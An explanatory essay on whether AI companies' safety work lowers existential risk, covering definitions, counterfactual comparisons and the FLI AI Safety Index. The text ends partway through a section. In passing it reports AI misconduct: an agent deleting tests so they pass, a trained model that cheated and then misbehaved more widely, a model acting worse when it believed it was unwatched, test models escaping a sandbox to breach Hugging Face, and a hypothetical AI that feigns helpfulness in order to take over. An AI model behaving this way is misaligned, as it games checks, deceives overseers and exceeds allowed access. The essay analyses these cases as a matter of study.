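# Whether AI companies' safety work reduces the existential risk from advanced AI

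## The question and the ideas it depends on

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. The companies that build the most capable systems now do much of this work. They test models for dangerous abilities, train them to refuse harmful requests, study their inner workings and write rules for when to hold a model back. Some leaders of these companies believe that AI could cause human extinction and that their safety work makes this less likely. Their critics, who include former employees, answer that the companies are building the technology they warn about. Part of this dispute concerns facts, such as how well a given method works. Much of it arises because people use the same words for different claims or compare the same work with different alternatives.

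### The terms

**Existential risk** is the probability of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic rather than existential when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but humanity could recover. The Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's population, was a catastrophe of this kind. Humanity cannot recover from an existential catastrophe, though some people may survive it. One of Grey and Segerie's examples is a world in which AI systems have permanently taken power from humanity.

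Philosophers still disagree about exactly how to define existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys several definitions, including a loss of expected value and a loss of potential. Suppose a disaster leaves a few thousand survivors with a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever rebuilding civilization. Humanity keeps its potential in a loose sense, because a great future remains possible, but nearly all the future's expected value is gone. Extinction counts under either definition, but it is harder to classify a future in which people live comfortably under AI systems they can no longer overrule.

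A **frontier model** is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, such as the newest versions of Claude, a chatbot from the company Anthropic. Which models qualify changes from year to year as more capable ones are released. Lawmakers need a more stable definition, so SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, uses computing power. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, gives the threshold as more than 10^26 computational operations, counting both a model's initial training and later modifications. A fixed threshold will match the actual frontier less well as computing gets cheaper, but a company can tell whether a model exceeds it.

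**Alignment** means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. If a programmer tells an AI agent to make a piece of software pass its tests and the agent deletes the tests, it has followed the instruction literally without doing what the programmer wanted, which is a small failure of alignment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, defines the term somewhat more broadly, as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The report adds that these humans may be developers, users or society as a whole, whose wishes can conflict. Misalignment could become an existential risk through loss of control, the report's term for a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Deleting tests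 does little harm, but the same fault in a system that could resist correction might lead to human extinction.

**Company safety work** is the research, testing, safeguards and internal rules that an AI developer pays for to prevent harm from its systems. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The companies released them with additional safeguards. Work counts as safety work if it is meant to prevent harm, even if it prevents none. The term therefore covers projects as different as a filter against abusive language and a study of whether models deceive their makers.

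A **safety framework** is a company's published rules for what it will do when its models reach stated levels of dangerous capability. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its own the Frontier Safety Framework. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025), version 2.0 commits the company to testing regularly for dangerous capabilities, strengthening safety and security measures when a model crosses a threshold, and pausing development or deployment if those measures cannot adequately manage the risk. These commitments are voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025.

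California has since required frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million to publish their frameworks. The think tank Brookings estimates that this applies to about five to eight companies. The frameworks must address "catastrophic risk", which the law, SB 53, defines with a threshold of contributing to the death or serious injury of 50 people, or to $1 billion in damages. A company could sharply reduce catastrophic risk in this sense without reducing the risk of extinction.

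### Four claims

When somebody says that AI companies' safety work is making the world safer, they may mean any of the following:

1. Companies do more safety work than before.
2. The work makes their present products safer.
3. The work lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe.
4. The work lowers that probability by enough to make up for the risk that the same companies create.

The evidence about companies' safety work is much better for some claims than for others. Anyone with access to staff lists and budgets can check whether companies do more safety work, and anyone with access to a product can test how safe it is. The effect on existential risk can't be measured this way, because no existential catastrophe has happened and the first would come too late for anyone to learn from it. The case for any such effect has to come from arguments, experiments on weaker systems and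 what is known about how companies behave. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades companies separately on current harms and existential safety, and Grey and Segerie note that in summer 2025 no company scored above a D on existential safety.

A company can do more safety work and make its products safer without reducing existential risk at all. In an invented example, a company named Larch expands its safety staff from 20 people to 200. They train its chatbot to refuse requests for weapon recipes and build a filter that catches most of the harmful answers it still gives. Harmful answers fall from 50 in every 100,000 conversations to 2.

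Now suppose that the danger to humanity in this imagined world comes from a system that Larch will build in three years, which will be able to do most of the company's research by itself. The system will behave well when it can tell that people are testing it and pursue other goals when it can tell that they aren't. Refusal training and filters do nothing to prevent this, so if the chance of an existential catastrophe was 5% before the hiring began, it is still 5% afterwards. Suppose also that the chance would have been 4% if Larch had never existed, because Larch's progress makes its rivals hurry. Then Larch has raised the risk by one percentage point, and the work of its 200 safety employees has not reduced it.

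If a few of the 200 instead work out a partial test for hidden behavior of this kind, the chance of catastrophe drops from 5% to 4.6%, and Larch's safety work does lower existential risk. The risk is still 0.6 percentage points higher than it would have been without Larch, and the safety team would have to lower it by a full point to offset what the company adds. The test may not improve the current chatbot, which has no hidden aims to find, so safety work can lower existential risk without improving any product on sale.

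Hardly anyone asks a car maker's brake engineers to make up for the risk their employer creates. The demand is easier to justify for an AI company's safety work, because car makers do not tell investors that their product might end the human race. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus warned that the technology it sells could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company also told investors its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. That figure covers AI from every developer, and Anthropic's own share of it could be large, small or, if the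 company's influence on others is good enough, negative. Somebody who accepts a figure of that size cannot defend the company by pointing to the number of its safety researchers, and has to argue instead that the total risk is lower with Anthropic in the race than without it.

Some people think that no such defense can succeed. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that no team could build a superintelligence with anything like modern methods and avoid a catastrophe. On this view, even the more cautious companies are reckless. Much of the wider disagreement depends on the technical question of whether any team could succeed. If none could, differences in care between companies matter little as long as they all keep pursuing superintelligence. But if careful developers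 have a real chance of success and careless ones have none, those differences could matter more than almost anything else.

### Compared with what?

The **counterfactual effect** of a piece of work is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. This sounds like a single number. It is not, because "without it" can describe several different worlds. Take Larch again, at the point where its safety team has brought the chance of catastrophe to 4.6%, with more invented figures:

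| Alternative | Chance of catastrophe in the alternative | Larch's actual course, by comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same race, with no safety work at Larch | 5.0% | 0.4 points better |
| The same race, with Larch's safety money going to outside researchers and public oversight | 4.3% | 0.3 points worse |
| Slower development by every company | 3.0% | 1.6 points worse |

The same team's work counts as a benefit, a mild waste or part of a disaster, depending on the row. Which row to use depends on who is choosing and what they can change. An engineer with a job offer from Larch's safety team cannot slow the industry, and should use the top row after asking who would otherwise take the job. A donor who could fund safety research at Larch or somewhere else needs the middle row. A legislature can slow every company at once, so it needs the bottom row, and an answer from the top row would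 badly mislead it.

People who argue about Anthropic in public are often comparing its work with different alternatives. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that on November 19, 2026, the day the company's shares began trading, Amodei spoke of a "gigantic difference" between how AI will go if people pay little attention to safety and how it will go if they are obsessed with it. In both cases, somebody builds the AI. That same day, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful AI on their own. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who said that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". The protesters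 were comparing Anthropic's course with a slower one, so they and Amodei could both be right.

An analogy Amodei used in a television interview on the same day illustrates the problem. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, reports that he compared AI that helps to build AI to a car that can suddenly go 200 miles per hour when its driver is used to 60. He said Anthropic has chosen to drive at 90 and use the rest of the surplus to build its models the right way. Driving at 90 is restrained compared with 200, but it is still 50 percent faster than the driver is used to.

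Comparing a company with its rivals can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the risk that a model's release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. This is a sensible measure for a decision about one release. But if six companies release equally dangerous models in the same month, each of the last five can truthfully report that its own model added little risk, even though the public still faces the danger. An estimate of one company's effect must also include how others respond. If Larch slowed down, for example, its customers and some of its staff would go to competitors.

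### Why people who feared AI founded AI companies

The leading developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, with DeepSeek and Zhipu AI among the Chinese ones. Several of them exist because of people who thought early on that AI might be catastrophic. These people reasoned, roughly, that somebody would build advanced AI whatever they did, and that the outcome would depend on how careful the builders were. They therefore wanted careful people to be among the builders and near the front, where they could study the most capable models and influence other developers. Sam Altman gave Musk a short version of this argument in a May 2015 message, included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Altman thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and concluded that it would be good for "someone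 other than Google to do it first".

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, could use artificial general intelligence (a system that equals people at almost all mental tasks) to create a dictatorship, according to a 2016 email that Tom's Hardware quotes. Altman, Musk and several others launched OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. An email that OpenAI later published shows that Altman planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone could release technology that might endanger humanity.

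In 2021, seven OpenAI employees made a similar argument against OpenAI and left to found Anthropic. Former employees told Nolan that the seven left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology, though some of these former employees also mentioned personal conflicts. Many of Anthropic's early staff and much of its early money came from effective altruists, who belong to a philanthropic movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said that AI's impact might be comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions and could start to arrive within a decade, and that the company was not confident this would go well. Anthropic granted that there were good reasons to be skeptical, but thought the possibility serious enough to prepare for.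 It hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety and a careful developer shows that care can be profitable. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Musk started xAI in 2023. Hagy (2023) observed at the time that Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, and that they were racing each other to build a superintelligence that would not do so.

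All these founders assumed the race would happen and asked who should be in it. This is roughly the comparison in the top row of Larch's table. It is convenient for people who want to build AI. Anthropic, for example, ended its first day of trading with a market value of about $1.75 trillion. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but each company founded as a safer alternative, OpenAI to Google and then Anthropic to OpenAI, also added a competitor to an industry where competition gives everyone a reason to hurry. Whether the founders lowered the risk depends on what would have taken their companies' place, and on how far they helped to start the race they thought was inevitable.

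## How much safety work companies do and how it is graded

Some founders of AI companies say that careful people should build AI. Outsiders can judge how careful those founders' own companies are by looking at inputs, procedures or outcomes. **Inputs** are the staff, money and computing power that a company devotes to safety. **Procedures** are what its employees do with those resources and what they publish about that work, such as tests before a release, safety frameworks and incident reports. **Outcomes** are how often the company's models misbehave or cause harm.

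Inputs, such as Larch's 200 safety employees, are the weakest evidence about existential risk because so much depends on what people do with them. They are mainly useful for ruling things out. For example, a company with three safety employees will not solve alignment on its own. Procedures are somewhat stronger evidence. Employees who never test whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon have no grounds for holding it back. But employees may test badly, executives may overrule them, and the tests may not measure catastrophic risk at all.

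Outcomes are the right measure for ordinary harms, but the absence of an existential catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of catastrophe were 5% a year, the probability of four years without one would be 0.95^4, or about 81%. If the chance were 0.1% a year, the probability would be 99.6%. Four years without a catastrophe therefore favor the lower figure by a factor of only about 1.2, and the AI systems in those years were weaker than the ones people fear.

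*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants proof that companies can cut the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. Companies could not prove that the risk is so low by counting years without a loss of control. Nuclear engineers calculate such figures from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but nobody has comparable failure rates for the parts of a neural network.

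### Staff, money and computing power

No leading company publishes an audited count of its safety staff. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time technical employees worked mainly on safety research. Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu AI, was the only one to give a number, "10+", and it described those employees' work as immediate product safety, such as preventing users from getting around a model's refusals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but didn't say how many people were in them.

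Outsiders have made rough estimates of how many people work on AI safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggested that the industry's safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the whole field, including people outside the companies, had about 1,100 full-time staff, about 600 of them technical. Its author guessed what fraction of each organization's employees worked on safety and conceded that some guesses might be too high, while one reader thought the total was far too low. These figures show that the field is small, but they are too rough to show whether a given company's share of safety staff rose or fell last year. A headcount also doesn't show who has left. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) mentions a run of departures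 from OpenAI's safety teams, including several senior alignment staff, and a company could replace them all with new graduates without changing its total.

Safety spending is even harder to measure, and there is no reliable figure for any leading company's total. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, went through Anthropic's October 2026 share filing closely and listed ten main points, which include commitments of roughly $800 billion for computing power but no safety budget. Mowshowitz also thought that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, presumably because investors were reading. A prospectus that leaves out safety spending is therefore poor evidence that the company spends little on it.

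OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its nonprofit arm, the OpenAI Foundation, has committed $25 billion to curing disease and "AI resilience", which includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. In March 2026 the foundation promised to invest at least the first $1 billion within a year. OpenAI did not say how much will go to each area, so safety could receive most of the money or very little.

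The best figure for how much safety work companies do is its share of computing power, or compute, which they need for almost everything. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development led by AI systems used about 12%. The estimate covers only one week, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety. It also leaves out the compute used to serve customers. A small share doesn't necessarily mean neglect, because writing a safety framework takes hardly any compute, while training a frontier model takes an enormous amount.

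Growth in compute makes such shares hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. If research compute grows at the same rate and safety's share stays at 6%, safety researchers will have four times as much compute in a year. Anthropic could truthfully announce a 300% increase in compute for safety research, but the people making its models more capable would also have four times as much.

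In August 2026, OpenAI said that a new system for monitoring its most capable models uses compute equal to about 20% of the compute it monitors, The Next Web reports. The system reads the reasoning a model writes out before it acts and alerts staff to anything suspicious. OpenAI did not say how much of its total compute it monitors. If that were a tenth, monitoring would add 2% to the total. The 20% and Anthropic's 6% are fractions of different things, so they can't be used to judge which company does more.

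Dean and Larsen (2026) propose better accounting in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would log the chip-hours and purpose of every computing job, and outsiders would audit the logs. Dean and Larsen warn that companies could cheat their basic method, but think further measures could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to confirm a big change, such as the fall in their example from 66% of compute to 20% for capabilities research, but it may be too coarse to measure a safety share that is itself about 6%. Auditors would also have to decide how to classify an experiment that makes a model better at following instructions, since it is both alignment research and product development.

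### How the AI Safety Index works

Procedures are easier to compare than budgets because companies publish many of them. The most prominent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, whose fourth edition came out in July 2026. It covers nine companies, which the institute chose based on their models' ranking on a public leaderboard, their continued investment and their location, with at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Institute staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, mostly from public sources such as research papers, company policies, safety benchmarks and news reports. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

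The evidence covers 37 indicators in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | What reviewers look at | Mainly measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing, rewards for reporting flaws | Procedures |
| Current harms | 9 | Benchmark scores, privacy, watermarks, safety incidents, military use | Outcomes |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How a company identifies, analyzes, treats and governs risks | Procedures |
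| Existential safety | 4 | Strategy, internal monitoring, safety research, support for outside researchers | Procedures |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers | Procedures |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published instructions for models, voluntary commitments, positions on regulation | Procedures |

Seven reviewers graded the evidence: David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur, Stuart Russell, Robert Trager and Yi Zeng. Five of them are professors of computer science or related fields, Trager directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, and Revanur runs Encode, a youth organization that campaigns for AI regulation. Each gave letter grades in the domains they knew best and were free to decide how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It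 then averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and averaged the six domain scores.

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
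| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

No company scored above D+ for existential safety, and six of the nine failed. (The text accompanying the table gives the highest grade as C-, which seems to be a mistake.) Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three companies, but ranked them above the rest for their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another objected to relying on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, arguing that detecting a problem does not prevent it.

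The overall score is a poor guide to existential safety, which makes up only a sixth of the score. A company with an F for existential safety and a B+ in the other five domains would score 2.75, higher than Anthropic.

The individual findings are often more useful than the letter grades. No company had tested the model under review in a human uplift trial, which measures whether people do better at a dangerous task with the model's help than without it. OpenAI disclosed that its employees were using the model widely before outside testers finished their work. This timing matters for loss of control, because a model that tried to sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere could do so inside the company before any customer saw it. OpenAI made much the same point in its survey answers, where it said it was improving its safeguards for internal use and described a system that already monitors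 its internal coding agents for misbehavior.

### Whether rising grades mean safer companies

The first edition, in December 2024, covered six companies. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a D+. In the winter 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI rose to a C+ and Google DeepMind to a C. In July 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept those grades, while OpenAI fell to a C.

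A grade can rise because a company behaves more safely, because it discloses more, or because the graders have changed what they look for. The rankings of Meta and xAI show how hard these causes are to separate. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that Meta was the only American company that did not answer the winter 2025 survey. Meta ranked sixth that winter, and xAI ranked fourth. In 2026 Meta answered the survey and rose to fourth, while xAI did not answer and fell to seventh.

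Both companies' conduct had also changed, so what looks like a reward for disclosure may partly reflect those changes. Meta had published a fuller safety framework and run more tests. Reviewers criticized xAI over reports that its chatbot, Grok, had produced sexual images of minors on a large scale. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so nobody outside it can tell how much each factor affected the scores.

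The criteria changed less. Of the 37 indicators, 35 come from the winter 2025 edition. The two new ones, safety incidents and military use, are both in the current harms domain and are more likely to lower a grade than raise it. Grades in that domain had already fallen by winter 2025, which Cumming attributes in large part to incidents involving ChatGPT, so the new indicators cannot explain the whole decline. Trager also joined the panel in 2026. If one of five graders in a domain is replaced by someone a full letter stricter than the grader they replace, a company's score in that domain drops by 0.2 and its overall score by about 0.03. OpenAI missed a C+ by only 0.02, so its lower letter grade is not evidence of worse conduct.

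Companies' grades for existential safety have barely changed. In winter 2025 every company had a D or an F, as Kulp reports, and in July 2026 the best had a D+. Reviewers credited some companies with more testing and fuller frameworks, but also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier pledges to pause. Meanwhile the models became much more capable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, found that work on responsible AI was growing more slowly than the deployment of AI. If a company's grade stays the same from one year to the next while its systems become more dangerous, the company may well pose more risk than before.

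### Objections to the grades

The most serious weakness is the reliance on public documents. The Future of Life Institute concedes that companies control what they disclose, that it cannot verify their claims, and that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. For example, it could not grade how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely publish that information. Z.ai told the institute that it has an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control but has not published it because the field is changing too fast. Z.ai received an F for existential safety, though its unpublished plan could be excellent or very thin.

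One can reply that secrecy is itself a fault in a company whose mistakes could harm everyone, and that five companies did answer the survey. This is a good defense of a low grade for information sharing, but a weaker one of a low grade for existential safety, since an unpublished precaution may work as well as a published one. The problem is worse for Chinese companies, which face more binding rules than American ones and make fewer voluntary promises. The institute therefore gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law, but they still had little information from the companies themselves.

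The grades also depend on the opinions of seven reviewers. There are no fixed weights within a domain, and readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed. But the institute publishes the evidence it gave them, so anyone who distrusts the panel can regrade the companies. A separate UC Berkeley assessment from April 2026, described in eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), covered Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and also found that their risk assessment needed stronger documentation and controls. This agreement gives the grades some support, but the support is limited because both groups judged largely the same published policies.

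The institute also organized a public statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until the technology is controllable and has public support, and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Failing grades help it argue for regulation. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several panel members share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the institute's statement.

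Those two indicators have little effect on the overall score. If reviewers weighed all ten indicators equally, the two would account for a thirtieth of it, or at most 0.14 points, while Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38. The reviewers, not the institute, assign the grades, and they probably would not have given Anthropic a B+ in any area if they only wanted to condemn the industry. General pessimism among the reviewers would lower every company's grade but barely change the ranking. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the letter grades, except where a domain rewards policies that the institute campaigns for.

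Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalizes open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It said that its customers can add the safety controls they need and that outsiders can inspect the models. The criticism is fair for one indicator, which measures whether a company prevents others from removing a model's safeguards. But Mistral also lacked a safety framework and a whistleblower policy, which a company can publish whether or not its models are open.

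Grades for safety procedures can be a poor guide to outcomes. Reviewers for the 2026 index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for the breadth of its tests. In July, some weeks after the index stopped taking evidence, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models escaped the isolated environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, The Next Web reports. The breach doesn't prove the grade was wrong, because a company that never tests its models for hacking avoids this kind of accident but may release a model with the same abilities without knowing it.

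The Future of Life Institute wants the index to pressure companies through their reputations, and its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that companies already discuss it internally. Such pressure works best on what the reviewers can see. A company can raise its grade by writing a better policy, which costs far less than delaying a model. The panel would have trouble telling whether anyone follows the policy.

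Outside inspectors working within AI companies could check how much safety work the companies do. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify its safety practices, report incidents and track figures such as the share of compute that goes to safety.

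## The case that company safety work lowers the risk

Defenders of company safety work seldom set out their whole argument in one place, but their essays and interviews add up to roughly this:

1. Whoever builds the first very capable AI systems will have to make them safe.
2. People inside the leading companies have the access and computing power to work out how.
3. Companies have reasons, commercial and otherwise, to adopt the methods that work.
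4. Good practice spreads from one company to its rivals and into law.
5. So more safety work at these companies lowers existential risk.

Two of the argument's most prominent advocates have a financial stake in it, though readers can judge its premises without trusting either man. Amodei runs Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, works there and is married to its president. Karnofsky volunteers this in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, and adds that people would rightly not see him as neutral wherever he worked.

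### Why the builders have to do it

Much of a model's behavior comes from its training, and the company that trains it chooses the data, decides which behavior to reward and can stop the training. Even a perfect alignment method discovered by an outsider would protect nobody until someone with access to the training used it.

Amodei describes a problem of this kind in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. Anthropic trained a version of Claude on tasks where it was possible to cheat, and told it not to. The model cheated anyway and then began to misbehave in other ways because, Amodei says, it had concluded it was a "bad person". When the researchers instead told the model to cheat whenever it could, because this would help them find flaws in the tasks, the wider misbehavior stopped. The experiment used the environments in which Anthropic trains its products, so an outsider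 could hardly have found or fixed the problem there.

AI companies need safety staff even if they don't invent their own safety methods. Outside researchers could develop the methods and write instructions for ordinary engineers at the companies to follow, which is a fair reason to fund outside research. But somebody inside the company still has to check that a published method works on an unreleased model trained in its own way.

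Critics who think no company can succeed see the premise as a reason to stop companies from building advanced AI. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that advises against working at these companies, argues that building an aligned superintelligence takes far more resources than building one that merely functions, and that the companies spend most of their resources on making one that functions.

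### What insiders can use

According to 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a safety researcher inside such a company may have stronger models, more compute, better experimental equipment, more information and better collaborators than one outside. Someone who writes a company's safety rules can also talk to the people who must follow them. These advantages are greatest when a company's best model is far ahead of anything outsiders can use.

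Interpretability research is a good example. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (March 2025), Amodei said that Anthropic had paid for an interpretability team for about four years while the work had no commercial value, and had published all of it. In a later experiment, the team altered a test model's internals so that it would act as if nobody was evaluating it, and the model behaved worse. A tester who can only type questions into a chatbot could not have learned this. Outsiders can run such experiments on open-weight models, but these are usually less capable than the best closed ones.

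The companies set the terms of this access. The Effective Altruism Forum essay warns that employees who make an important discovery about alignment may be bound by an agreement not to take it elsewhere. The 80,000 Hours guide notes that, until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to promise not to criticize it. The guide also warns that high pay could make people slow to leave and that their colleagues may gradually talk them out of their concerns.

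Defenders can reply that companies publish a good deal of safety research, and that insiders carry what they know into other jobs. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* mentions Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. Their careers are better evidence for the value of having worked at an AI company than for the value of staying at one. Karnofsky says that nonprofits have a neutrality no company can offer, and he doesn't claim that only insiders do good work.

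### What companies gain from safety

A business that uses an AI agent to handle its invoices wants the agent to follow instructions, keep customers' data private and report unfinished work rather than fake results. Alignment research is therefore partly product development, and Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's focus on safety has helped it win large companies as customers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of company safety work. People compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. The method spread through the industry because it makes chatbots better behaved and more useful. Karnofsky compares this kind of work to solar power, which needed expensive research at first but eventually became competitive on its own merits. People in the field call the extra burden of being careful a "safety tax", and Karnofsky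 thinks a company that makes good choices can get very large benefits from a very small tax.

Safety work also helps with hiring. Karnofsky believes that many of Anthropic's best people joined because they wanted the company to take on the extra costs of safety, and that their talent lets it bear those costs. Safety work can also protect a company from more immediate harm. If a model leaks medical records or helps a customer commit fraud, the company may face lawsuits, bad publicity and legislators who want to regulate it. Even an executive who didn't care about existential risk would therefore pay for some precautions.

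Critics answer that work which pays for itself isn't really safety work. Karnofsky took this worry seriously before he joined Anthropic. In *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century*, a 2023 post on his blog Cold Takes, he suggested asking whether a wish for commercial success could justify a supposedly public-spirited decision just as well. This is a good test of a company's motives but not of the work's effects, since a method adopted out of greed may still prevent a disaster.

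In June 2024, current and former OpenAI staff published an open letter saying that AI companies have financial incentives "to avoid effective oversight", a line quoted in a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A company can have these incentives and still want a safe product, just as an airline that doesn't want its planes to crash may still lobby for fewer inspections. But these incentives mean that outsiders will often have to take the company's word for how safe its product is.

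### Where the commercial motive ends

Customers pay to avoid faults they notice, so competition for their business would eliminate an AI agent that deletes tests. But Karnofsky points out that an AI system that wanted to take over might do best by being as helpful and honest as possible, and waiting while people put it in charge of more and more. Customers would love such a system, so competition would reward it.

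Some harms are also too large for a company to pay for. Suppose that Larch, the imaginary company from earlier, is worth $200 billion and is considering a safeguard that costs $100 million. The safeguard would lower the chance of a catastrophe by one in 10,000, and the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage. For the public, the safeguard is worth $10 trillion × 0.0001, or $1 billion, ten times its cost. Larch's shareholders can lose no more than the $200 billion they own, so to them it is worth at most $20 million. They would be at least $80 million better off without it, even though the catastrophe would ruin them. The gap is wider for extinction, because no one would survive to sue the company.

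Delay weakens the motive further. If a flaw in this year's model passes to its successors and causes harm in ten years, the executives who skipped the safeguard may have sold their shares and retired. The motive also weakens when many parties share the blame or the loss. A court can't easily make one company pay for a disaster to which six companies contributed, and a customer won't pay much extra for a precaution whose benefit is spread across eight billion people. Economists call a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker an **externality**, and existential risk is close to the largest possible.

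As a safeguard against biological weapons, Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous answers. Amodei writes that for some models they account for close to 5% of the cost of serving customers. Few customers would notice if the classifiers disappeared. Some other companies have installed classifiers too, but they aren't required to keep them, and Amodei fears that companies will start removing them to save money. He says no single company can solve this problem by acting voluntarily.

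Anthropic pays the 5% anyway, so its leaders' values evidently have some effect. But other companies' leaders may have different values, and Amodei expects competition to make it increasingly hard for anyone to focus on the risk of AI systems escaping control. He concludes that legislation is the only solution. For the harms that matter most to existential risk, then, commercial incentives are not enough without conscience or the law.

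### How practices spread to rivals

Defenders cite safety frameworks more than any other example. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies all followed within a few months. 80,000 Hours says more cautiously that Anthropic's policy seems to have influenced the ones OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced over the following year.

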